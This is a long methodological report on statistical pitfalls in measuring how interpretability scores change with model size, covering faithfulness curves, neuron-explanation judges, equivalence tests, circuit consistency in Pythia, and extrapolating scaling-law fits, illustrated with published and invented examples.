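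Comparing whole faithfulness curves avoids choosing one circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarize the curve by the area under it and by the area between it and perfect faithfulness. They designed both measures to compare discovery methods, and note that the best and worst possible values for a real network are hard to know.

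The area under the curve is also insensitive to size differences between small circuits, because the horizontal axis is linear. If one model's faithfulness rises from 0 at 0.5% of edges to 1 at 1%, its area is about 0.99. If another model's faithfulness is still 0 at 2% of edges and reaches 1 at 5%, its area is about 0.97. A logarithmic axis would make this difference clearer, but 1% of edges would still not mean the same thing in both models. Also plotting faithfulness against the number of edges would help, though the two curves may support different conclusions.

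Using the same intervention on every model removes one source of variation, although it can disturb some models more than others. Matching task accuracy is harder. Among the four main models in MIB, accuracy on IOI is 0.99 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 0.92 for GPT-2 small, 0.83 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.71 for Llama-3.1 8B. On addition, Llama scores 0.96 and GPT-2 small scores 0.00. A study could keep only the prompts that every model answers correctly. About 54% of the IOI prompts would remain if errors were independent across models, but no addition prompts would. The remaining prompts would be easier than average, so the result would apply to a narrower task.

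Converting scores to ranks removes units, but it also removes magnitudes. Ranks would hide the difference between a top head that accounts for 90% of the effect in one model and a top head that accounts for 9% in another. Comparing functional roles is more informative. Makou and colleagues, for example, labelled heads by where they attend, and found that heads with the expected copying pattern were concentrated in the common core in every model above 70M. However, each label needs a definition and a cut-off, and a role performed by a single head in one model may be split across several in another. Finding a component also doesn't explain what it does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing circuit benchmarks test only location, and introduces one for explanations.

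Components with a known function provide the most direct check on a method. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. Such artificial models may lack the backup components found in ordinary networks. A method that passes on one small model could also do worse on larger ones, as EAP-IG appeared to do in Pythia. Training models of several sizes to implement the same circuit would test for this.

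### Explanations from a fixed judge

Automated explanations of neurons raise a related problem, because the score depends on a second model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI's 2023 study scored explanations. The *subject* is the model that contains the neuron. GPT-4, the *explainer*, writes an explanation based on text that strongly activates the neuron. A *simulator* uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

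Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. Using the same judge for every subject model makes the procedure consistent, but low scores could still reflect either the neurons' complexity or the judge's limits. A neuron might respond to a clear pattern that GPT-4 misses or can't describe briefly. OpenAI also found that average scores rose with the explainer's capability, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

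A low score for neurons doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is hard to understand. In one layer, neurons had an average score of 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random text, while directions found by searching for easily explained combinations of neurons averaged 0.718. Larger models could therefore have less interpretable neurons without having less interpretable layers. Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores for sparse autoencoder features, which are also combinations of neurons, rose with model size, even in randomised networks.

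Correlation also leaves out whether the explanation captures the neuron's effect on the output. A more demanding score replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones:

score = 1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron's average activation)

This requires many more runs of the subject model, and the denominator can again be small. If one neuron matters less in a larger model, both changes may be close to zero, which makes their ratio noisy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes another intervention. If a neuron supposedly represents years, the researcher replaces its activation with the one from a different input and checks whether the model's answer to "The year after Y is" changes as expected.

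Testing several explainers on several subject models can show how much the explainer contributes to the trend. In a hypothetical case, a weak explainer scores 0.30 on a small subject and 0.15 on a large one, while a strong explainer scores 0.40 and 0.35. The score falls by 0.15 with the weak explainer but only 0.05 with the strong one, which suggests that much of the original trend came from the weak explainer. If the fall were 0.15 for every explainer, including people, the neurons would be a more likely cause. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would also help, because OpenAI's explanation concerns later layers and could account for part of the fall without any change in the early ones.

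## Claiming that size makes no difference

When an interpretability score shows no relation to model size, a paper can claim either that it detected no trend or that any trend is smaller than a stated amount. The second claim requires a precise estimate, but even a poor study can support the first. In the earlier invented example, three model sizes gave a 95% interval of ± 0.46 around the slope, so almost no realistic trend would have been significant.

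Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the only basis for the claim was a non-significant test.

### Testing whether a trend is too small to matter

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the slope is zero and looks for evidence against it. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the slope is large enough to matter:

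1. Before seeing the results, choose the smallest slope that would matter, such as 0.05 per tenfold increase in size.
2. Estimate the slope and its 90% interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, conclude that any trend is smaller than 0.05 in either direction.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One is for rejecting slopes of 0.05 or more, and the other is for rejecting slopes of −0.05 or less. The true slope can't be beyond both bounds, so the risk of a false claim of equivalence stays at 5%.

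The earlier design, with five sizes and one run of each, had a standard error of 0.032. With three degrees of freedom, the multiple for a 90% interval is 2.35, so the interval extends about 0.076 either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would not support a claim that the slope is below 0.05. Five runs at each size would narrow the interval to ± 0.052, which is still slightly too wide. Ten sizes with one run each would give ± 0.047, but the estimate would have to fall within 0.003 of zero to support the claim.

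Passing the test reliably takes more precision than that. Lakens's approximate sample-size formula implies that the bound must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero for an 80% chance of passing when the true slope is zero. For a bound of 0.05, the standard error would have to be about 0.017, and even smaller with only a few model sizes.

Combining this test with an ordinary one gives four possible outcomes. The table uses invented results from ten sizes and a bound of 0.05.

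| Estimated slope | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.018 to 0.038 | −0.025 to 0.045 | Any trend is too small to matter |
| 0.010 | −0.064 to 0.084 | −0.082 to 0.102 | Undetermined |
| 0.025 | 0.010 to 0.040 | 0.007 to 0.043 | There is a trend, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.080 | 0.034 to 0.126 | 0.022 to 0.138 | There is a trend, and it may be large enough to matter |

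The first two studies have the same estimate, and both could truthfully report no significant trend, but only the first has evidence that size makes little difference.

Some claims need only one of the two bounds. The claim that larger models are not easier to interpret is compatible with a steep fall in the score, so only the upper end of the 90% interval matters.

Choosing the bound is the hard part. If no theoretical or practical reason favors a particular value, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has a good chance of detecting. The bound then depends on the study's budget. For the five-size design, it would be at least 0.09 per tenfold increase in size, or 0.19 over the whole range, which few readers would call negligible. A better method is to decide what difference between the smallest and largest models would change someone's plans, then divide it by the number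 of tenfold steps between them.

### Nine vision models with similar scores

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether scale had made the units of vision models easier to understand. Their nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images, while ImageNet, the standard training set, has about one million.

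For each question, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a single unit, and the other side showed nine from the opposite extreme. Between them were two new images, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit more. The eighteen reference images were photographs in one version and synthetic images in the other. A program made the synthetic images by adjusting pixels to push the unit's activation up or down.

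For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. Participants answered 40 real questions and five obvious ones included to check their attention. In total, the study collected 133,310 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the responses passed all quality checks.

With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and few differences between models were significant. People did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest, and no better with larger models or models trained on more data. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both. With synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images scored significantly higher than every other model except GoogLeNet, so the method could detect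 differences between models.

When planning their sample size, Zimmermann and colleagues also wrote that they would consider a gap of 10 percentage points practically relevant. But they tested for differences, not equivalence, and applied Holm's correction for comparing many pairs of models. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0014. This makes it easier to reach a finding of "no difference".

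An equivalence test would probably have supported much of their conclusion. Scores in their pilot study had a standard deviation of 0.15, or 15 points. With 84 units per model, the 90% interval for the difference between two models is then about ± 4 points, so any pair with an observed gap below six points would pass the test at their bound of 10 points.

The trend across all nine models is less precise, because it has only nine observations and covers only a thirteenfold range of sizes. A rise of 10 points over that range is a slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in size. If the sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and the estimated slope were zero, the test would pass if the scores' standard deviation around the line were below about five points. The scores with photographs were close enough together to make this plausible, so the study is fairly good evidence against a 10-point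 rise across these models.

These results are much weaker evidence that size has no effect when nothing else changes, because the nine models also differ in architecture and training. If extra parameters raised the score by five points and newer designs lowered it by five, the results would look the same. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to a controlled comparison of size, but they are only one pair. The two comparisons of training data have a similar problem, because the models that learned from captioned images also had a different training objective.

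The kind of unit also varied between models. The researchers sampled only the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet and only the feedforward layers in vision transformers. In most of the other models, they sampled convolution and normalisation layers throughout the network.

The main task was also as easy as possible, because both new images came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When the researchers drew the images from slightly less extreme responses, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. They tried these harder versions only on two ResNet-50 models that differed in training data. People might therefore understand a unit's more ordinary behaviour better, or worse, in larger models.

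### Averages that hide opposite trends

Even a very precise average slope can hide opposite trends. Suppose that half of a model's units gain 0.06 per tenfold increase in size and the other half lose 0.06. The average slope is zero, and adding models only makes the estimate of that average more precise. The average would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 0.05, even though both groups have slopes outside that bound.

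Dravid and colleagues found that recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest do not, which could produce a flat average. Recurring neurons also make up a shrinking share of the total, which further reduces their influence on the average. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Share of recurring neurons | Their score | Score of the rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
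| Small | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 7% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Large | 5% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

If 5% of units were recurring, a random sample of 84 would contain about four of them. Zimmermann and colleagues could therefore have reported correct results and still missed such a divergence. Nobody has shown that it occurred in their nine models, which were smaller than most models in the later study and included different architectures.

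Some pooled measures can't show any change. Dravid and colleagues sorted the texts that most activate Pythia's recurring neurons into five types, then divided each type's share of those texts by its share of the whole text collection. The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. An average of the five ratios, weighted by each type's share of the collection, would be exactly 1 for every model.

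Interpretability can also rise in some layers and fall in others, which an average over layers would conceal. In the two vision models trained on 400 million images, Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in later layers were more interpretable than those in earlier ones. This correlation with depth was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. They suggest that large training sets may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so.

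Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which they measured opposite effects, in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They studied whether the distances between a model's representations of the tokens in a prompt resemble distances in a tree. Any four tokens can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the researchers add the distances within the two pairs. The score is half the difference between the two largest sums, divided by the largest distance in the prompt. In a perfect tree the two largest sums are always equal, so the score is zero.

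The comparison covers two sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, in the general Qwen2.5 models and in a version specialised for mathematics. The table gives the change in the median score at the final layer. A negative number means the larger model is more tree-like.

| Prompts | General models | Mathematics models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Programming tasks | +0.021 | +0.093 |
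| Pronoun puzzles | −0.022 | +0.039 |
| Questions that test truthfulness | −0.051 | +0.031 |
| All prompts together | −0.029 | +0.035 |

In the general models, values rose for two types of prompt and fell for two. The pooled change was −0.029 partly because the two types that fell supply three-quarters of the prompts. If each type had equal weight, the average change would be −0.007. The general and mathematics models also moved in opposite directions overall, so pooling them makes the effect of size look even weaker. Differences between model families were much larger. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the median ranged from 0.429 to 0.633.

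These results come from one training run per size, so the signs might change after retraining. The scores also can't have been calculated with the printed formula. That formula can't give a value above 0.5, because the triangle inequality prevents the two largest sums from differing by more than the largest distance. Many of the published medians are higher, and those in the middle layers are above 0.99. The table still illustrates the effect of pooling, but its numbers may not measure resemblance to a tree.

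Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results from several depths and matching models by family, size and type of input. To support a claim of no trend, researchers should also run a separate equivalence test for each group. If they claim that every group passes, they don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a single failure would refute the claim.

### Circuits across the Pythia suite

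Other claims of consistency concern mechanisms. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through Pythia's 300 billion training tokens:

- indirect object identification (IOI), described earlier, where the model has to name the right person
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a person named earlier in the sentence
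- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

At each checkpoint, they scored the model's edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the previous section. They then searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the full model's performance. The model sizes and tasks covered by the evidence vary from claim to claim.

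| What they compared | Sizes | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When performance improves | 70M to 12B | All four | Similar token counts, with exceptions |
| When types of attention head appear | 70M to 2.8B | IOI and later years | Similar token counts |
| The algorithm | 160M to 2.8B | IOI | Same main steps |
| Which components belong to the circuit | 70M to 2.8B | All four | Changes during training |
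| Number of components in the circuit | 70M to 2.8B | All four | Grows with model size |

Most models developed *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, soon after two billion tokens. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the correct name in IOI, appeared between two and eight billion. This is a small part of a 300-billion-token run, but it is a fourfold range. Pythia's checkpoints are also far apart at this stage, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so two models could seem to develop a head at the same time even if one needed nearly twice as many tokens. Trott's analysis of repeated Pythia runs suggested that one kind of attention appears earlier in larger models.

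The main exception was IOI performance. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned the task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues did not extract circuits from those two larger models because doing so required too much compute, so they could not examine why.

The choice of tasks made consistency more likely. The researchers chose tasks that even small models could learn, and all the models except the 70M one finished with similar performance. They acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, might give different results.

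The IOI algorithm has three steps. Induction heads and heads that detect repeated words first identify the name that occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* then direct the name-mover heads away from it. Finally, the name-movers copy the other name, while *copy suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated one. At each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady through training in every model from 160M to 2.8B. However, the 160M model's circuit did not use the heads that detect repeated words.

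Tigges and colleagues set thresholds for finding a circuit (80% of performance) and for labelling name-mover and copy suppression heads (a score above 10%), but they set no minimum similarity for two circuits to count as consistent. The 50% and 70% figures describe the results and were not criteria chosen in advance. If the share is 50%, half of the effect at a step comes from heads the researchers did not classify, and those heads could work differently in each model. The evidence better supports a common outline for this one algorithm than identical mechanisms.

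The paper reports the Jaccard index, a similarity measure, but only between checkpoints of the same model. Circuits in larger models usually changed less during training. Comparing models of different sizes this way needs a baseline, because the index depends on how much of the model a circuit contains. Two random circuits that each include half of a model's components have an expected index of about 0.33, compared with about 0.05 if each includes a tenth.

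Individual heads changed roles even when performance did not change. In the 160M model, one head began acting as a name-mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for producing the next item in a sequence lost that function just as another head took it over.

Circuit size varied across models. The number of components correlated with model size at 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.90 for later years and 0.60 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so only the later-years correlation is significant on its own. The 2.8B model also has about 20 times as many heads and MLPs as the 70M model, so a circuit can gain components while becoming a smaller share of the network.

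### What a claim of consistency should report

"Consistent across scale" could refer to any row of the last table, so a paper should name the property that stays the same and the sizes and tasks on which it was measured. It should also give:

- the largest difference that would still count as consistent, with a reason for it, chosen before the analysis
- the 90% interval for the trend, with the number of model sizes and training runs behind it
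- for circuits, the similarity between models of different sizes, next to the value expected by chance and the value for two runs of the same size
- separate results for the layers, tasks, model families or groups of neurons that might move in opposite directions
- evidence that the method can detect a difference of the size that matters

For an invented study of IOI, the result might read: "Across seven Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, with one run each, the share of the final step explained by known heads rose by 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in size (90% interval −3 to 5). We had decided in advance that a change below 6 points would not affect our conclusions." If the interval had been −10 to 12, the researchers could say only that they had not detected a trend.

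## Extrapolating a fitted line to larger models

A trend that is well supported at every tested size still describes only those sizes. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so researchers often extend a fitted line to models they can't train or inspect. The extension looks small on a logarithmic axis. At two centimetres per factor of ten, the original Pythia suite spans about 4.5 centimetres, and another six centimetres extend the line from 12 billion parameters to 12 trillion, a thousandfold increase.

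### The prediction interval

Suppose the relationship really is a straight line, and larger models scatter around it as much as the tested ones did. The 95% interval for the score of one new model is then

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here x₀ is the base-ten logarithm of the new model's size, ŷ is the height of the line at that size, n is the number of models in the fit, and s is the standard deviation of their scores around the line. t is the same multiple that made slope intervals so wide in small studies. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for the error in the line's height, and the last term for the error in its slope, which grows with the square of x₀'s distance from the centre of the data.

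With five sizes evenly spaced from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, t is 3.18 and Σ(x − x̄)² is 2.5. If s is 0.05, the intervals are:

| Size of the new model | Quantity under the root | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (centre of the data) | 1.2 | ± 0.17 |
| 10 billion (largest size tested) | 1.6 | ± 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 2.8 | ± 0.27 |
| 1 trillion | 4.8 | ± 0.35 |

In the invented example from the start of the report, the score was 0.62 at 10 billion parameters and rose by 0.06 per tenfold increase in size, so the fitted line predicts 0.74 at 1 trillion. The interval around that prediction runs from 0.39 to 1.09. Because the score can only range from 0 to 1, only a result below 0.39 would contradict the forecast.

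Fitting the line to ten model sizes over the same range would narrow the last two intervals to ± 0.17 and ± 0.21, mostly because the critical t value falls to 2.3. Adding more models would not narrow either interval below about ± 0.10, because the new model's result would still scatter around the fitted line.

Charts often shade a narrower band, calculated without the 1 under the root. That band is a confidence interval for the fitted line, so an individual model can easily fall outside it. At 100 billion parameters, it would be ± 0.21 instead of ± 0.27.

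### Curves that agree on the data and then separate

The interval assumes that a straight line is the right form, and that assumption is usually the larger risk. The three curves below use x for the number of factors of ten above 100 million parameters:

- logarithm: 0.40 + 0.10x
- power law: 0.406 · 10^(0.087x)
- saturating curve: 0.75 − 0.36 · 10^(−0.176x)

| Model size | Logarithm | Power law | Saturating curve |
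|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 billion | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 100 billion | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1 trillion | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 10 trillion | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

These curves differ by less than 0.02 between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, but by up to 0.22 at 1 trillion. If single runs scatter by 0.05, a study of five model sizes would need roughly 25 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of telling the power law from the saturating curve.

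If the score can't exceed 1, the power law must fail before 10 trillion parameters, and the logarithm must eventually fail too. The bound doesn't show where the failure begins, though. A line with the earlier slope of 0.06 would not reach 1 until about 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters, but the real curve could flatten at 20 billion. Fitting the log-odds of the score, log(y/(1 − y)), keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, but it still assumes a ceiling of 1 when the true ceiling could be 0.75. No smooth curve can predict a real discontinuity beyond the tested sizes.

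### A straight line on log-log axes

Because a power law is a straight line on log-log axes, researchers often treat a straight plot with a high R² as evidence for one. That evidence can be weak. For example, the function x/ln x, which approximates the number of primes below x, is not a power law. Its slope on log-log axes is 1 − 1/ln x, which rises from 0.89 at x = 10,000 to 0.93 at x = 1 million and approaches 1 as x grows. Yet a line fitted to five evenly spaced points in that range has a slope of 0.91 and an R² above 0.9999.

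Extending that line a thousandfold gives a value only 19% too low, so the wrong functional form has little effect on the forecast in this case. It has more effect on the interpretation, because someone counting recurring neurons would report a fixed exponent of 0.91, and might build a theory to explain it, when the true exponent keeps rising.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, give a more general warning about such plots. Their subject is distributions, meaning how often values of different sizes occur, as with the populations of cities. A common method there is to draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a line by least squares. They generated 10,000 artificial values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and this method gave between 1.2 and 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave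 2.50 for continuous values and 2.49 for whole numbers. (It needs the right assumptions too. When they applied the version for continuous values to whole numbers, it gave 4.46.)

Those errors come from fitting histograms, so they don't directly apply to a study that chooses its model sizes and regresses a score on them. But they also point out that a least-squares fit doesn't show whether the data follow a power law, even when it returns the right exponent, and that does apply here. R² has the same limitation because it measures how close the points are to one line and doesn't compare that line with other curves.

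Clauset and colleagues recommend testing whether the data deviate from the power law by more than chance would explain, then comparing the power law with specific alternatives. They applied this to 24 real datasets that people had conjectured to follow power laws, and ruled the power law out for some. With three to six model sizes, as in the recurring-neuron study, such tests would seldom rule anything out. A paper with so few points can still plot two or three plausible curves and report how much their forecasts differ.

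Even when a power law is the right form, uncertainty in its exponent has a larger effect the further the line is extended. Over a thousandfold increase in the number of neurons, an exponent of 0.5 gives 32 times as many recurring neurons, and an exponent of 0.7 gives 126 times as many. If 10% of neurons recur in the smaller model, the share in the larger one is 0.3% with the first exponent and 1.3% with the second.

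### Analysts' choices

Papers often say little or nothing about the decisions behind a fitted curve, such as where to start the fit. Suppose five models from 100 million to 10 billion parameters score 0.40, 0.52, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63. A line fitted to all five gives 0.88 at 1 trillion parameters. Dropping the smallest model, which an analyst might reasonably call too small to be representative, lowers the forecast to 0.78, and dropping the two smallest lowers it to 0.73.

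The best evidence on how much such choices matter comes from *scaling laws*, which are formulas that predict a model's performance, usually its loss, from its size, training tokens or compute. The most widely used form comes from the Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is model size, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and text. The fit has to estimate E, A, B, α and β.

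*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling trends, 45 of which quantified the trend with a formula. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or checkpoints needed to repeat the fit. Papers that reported their number of data points used between 4 and several hundred, and most of them used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. More than half reported no meaningful validation of their law. The survey also found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate.

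They then refitted scaling laws to three sets of models, changing one decision at a time. The first set was a reconstruction of the Chinchilla data, the second came from a later replication study, and the third was models they trained themselves, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They were mainly interested in the best number of training tokens per parameter for a given compute budget, which the Chinchilla study put at about 20.

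| Decision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Formula | An earlier formula, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, kept implying that the best amount of training data was a single data point |
| Range of tokens per parameter | At large budgets, fits to models with ratios up to 18 put the best ratio below 18, and fits to models with ratios of 22 or more put it above 22 |
| Range of sizes | Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters shifted the predicted ratio greatly |
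| Learning rate | Using one rate for every size, instead of tuning it for each, changed the results dramatically |
| Counting parameters | Leaving out embeddings changed the law substantially in the replication data, and the gap widened with size |
| Starting values for the fit | In their own data, the most thorough search produced the law furthest from the published Chinchilla one |

The row on tokens per parameter is especially worrying for extrapolation. The fits confirmed whatever range the experimenters chose to test, so a researcher could have found support for an initial guess of either 15 or 30.

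Li and colleagues also advise against taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, which they found to be very common. Taking logarithms changes the weight of each error. Recording 10 instead of 15 is an error of 0.18 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, while recording 1,000 instead of 1,005 is an error of 0.002, so the smallest models can dominate the fit. This weighting is appropriate if errors are proportional to the score. That may be true of some counts, but a researcher should check it against repeated runs.

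Their checklist covers four stages, and most of it applies equally well to interpretability scores:

- the formula, including the reasoning behind it and any assumptions about how its variables interact
- the training runs, including how many there were, at which sizes and on how much data, how the researchers counted parameters, and which settings changed with size
- the measurements, including which checkpoints they used and whether they interpolated, rescaled or otherwise altered the scores
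- the fit, including its error measure, algorithm and starting values, any points left out, and how the researchers checked the result

Li and colleagues say that no set of steps guarantees a good fit. Reporting these details at least lets a reader try the alternatives. Loss is comparatively easy to fit because researchers can measure it precisely on a large amount of text. An interpretability score that depends on sampled neurons or human raters would probably be less stable under the same changes.

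### Different parameters that fit equally well

Even with the same data, formula and error measure, very different curves can fit about equally well. The saturating curve in the earlier table has a ceiling of 0.75. Another curve, 1 − 0.605 · 10^(−0.087x), has a ceiling of 1, but its different exponent offsets the higher ceiling and keeps it within about 0.005 of the first at every size from 100 million to 10 billion parameters. The curve with the higher ceiling reaches a score of 0.70 at roughly 300 billion parameters, while the first needs about 7 trillion, more than twenty times as many.

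Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem in scaling laws. They call it the Rashomon effect, after the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models that fit the same data about equally well. In one artificial dataset, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. Extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6.

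A 1% tolerance is strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three parameters to 30 points, the usual 95% confidence region includes fits with squared errors up to about 33% above the minimum, so a range based on a 1% tolerance leaves out many curves that are consistent with the data.

Researchers usually fit the Chinchilla formula by starting a search from many combinations of parameter values and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei did this for four real datasets, with 3,125 starting points each, and then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well. Across the datasets, the compute needed to reach a target loss was 14 to 146 times higher under the most pessimistic of these curves than under the most optimistic. Their search could have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges may be wider.

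Some of that spread comes from searches that missed the best fit, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Using more starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data a search from 32 points found a better fit than the one from 3,125.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a method that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates, for each box, a lower limit on the error of any fit inside it. If a known fit has a smaller error than that limit, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all the near-optimal fits. For the artificial dataset, which needed a formula with three parameters, finding each end of this range took less than a minute. With five parameters and very tight tolerances, the calculation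 exceeded their computing budget.

Interpretability trends usually involve two or three parameters, so researchers could easily report such a range, but it would not replace a prediction interval. As Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge, their analysis treats each measured loss as fixed, although another seed would have given a different loss.

### Testing a forecast on a held-out size

A *held-out size* is a model size that researchers leave out of the fit and then use to test its forecast. The test is informative only if the forecast could easily have been wrong. In the five-size design, holding out the 10-billion-parameter model leaves four sizes from which to predict its score. With s still at 0.05, the interval is ± 0.34, so almost any score would count as a success. A good forecast for a model 10 times larger than those in the fit is also only weak support for a forecast for one 1,000 times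 larger. And if researchers try several formulas and keep the one that best matches the held-out model, that model has become part of the fit.

The most ambitious test of this kind for interpretability scores comes from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models around labelled concepts. They insert a module between the transformer and its output layer to split the transformer's final activations into three parts: a combination of 33,732 known concepts with human-readable labels, a combination of about 101,000 unlabelled concepts, and a remainder that neither explains. The company used this design for its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B.

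To forecast a larger model's properties, Madsen and colleagues ran *equal-compute sweeps*, in which researchers fix a compute budget and train several model sizes with it, giving the larger models less text. They used four budgets from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with four to six sizes at each, or roughly 16 to 24 checkpoints per model family. Because the sweep varies size and training tokens separately, it can distinguish their effects better than a suite with a single matching rule can.

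Each checkpoint also went through its own final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero, so the study didn't compare finished models with unfinished ones. One metric fell three- to tenfold during this phase, and the R² of its trend with compute rose from 0.14 to about 0.8. Several checkpoints can share the earlier part of one training run, so they are not fully independent. The peak learning rate was 0.0004 at every size, which removes one confounder, although a single rate may suit some sizes better than others.

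Madsen and colleagues measured four properties:

- *concept loss*, the error in predicting which labelled concepts appear in a passage
- *independence loss*, how much the known and unknown parts overlap statistically
- *concept contribution*, the share of the output logits' magnitude that comes from the concept module and not from the remainder
- *concept alignment*, a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its label

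They fitted each one with a curve that levels off,

m = e ± A·C^(−β)

where C is training compute and e is the value that the metric approaches. They also fitted a version with separate terms for size and tokens, in the style of the Chinchilla formula. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 246 times the largest budget in the sweep, while the sweep itself covered only a 31-fold range.

| Metric | Value in Steerling-8B | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Fitted value at the largest sweep budget |
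|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.16 | 0.62 | about 7.1 |
| Concept contribution | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.844 | about 0.82 |
| Concept alignment | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.97 | about 3.6 |

The last column follows from the published parameters of the compute curve and gives a simple baseline that assumes nothing changes beyond the sweep.

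Madsen and colleagues conclude that small models predicted three of the four metrics well and that independence loss turned out better than forecast. Independence loss was better only than the compute curve's forecast, which was 39% too high. The forecast from the curve with separate terms for size and tokens was 60% too low, so the model did much worse than that forecast. The small models left the eventual limit of this metric very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0 to 3.7 for the compute curve.

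The successful forecasts are less impressive when compared with a baseline that assumes no change. The compute curve missed concept contribution by 0.04, and the baseline would have missed it by about 0.05. For concept alignment, the errors are 0.10 and roughly 0.2. The forecast of concept loss was within 0.0004, but the value itself was only 0.002, so the error was about a fifth of it. The compute curve improved most on the baseline for independence loss, because it predicted a large fall, even though it got the amount wrong.

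The choice of formula mattered. A straight line fitted to concept alignment has a slope of 0.449 per tenfold increase in compute and would have predicted a value above 4.5 for Steerling-8B. A straight line fitted to independence loss would have predicted a negative value, which is impossible. The model's ordinary validation loss was 2.72, compared with predictions of 2.61 from the Chinchilla formula and about 2.25 from a straight line on logarithmic axes.

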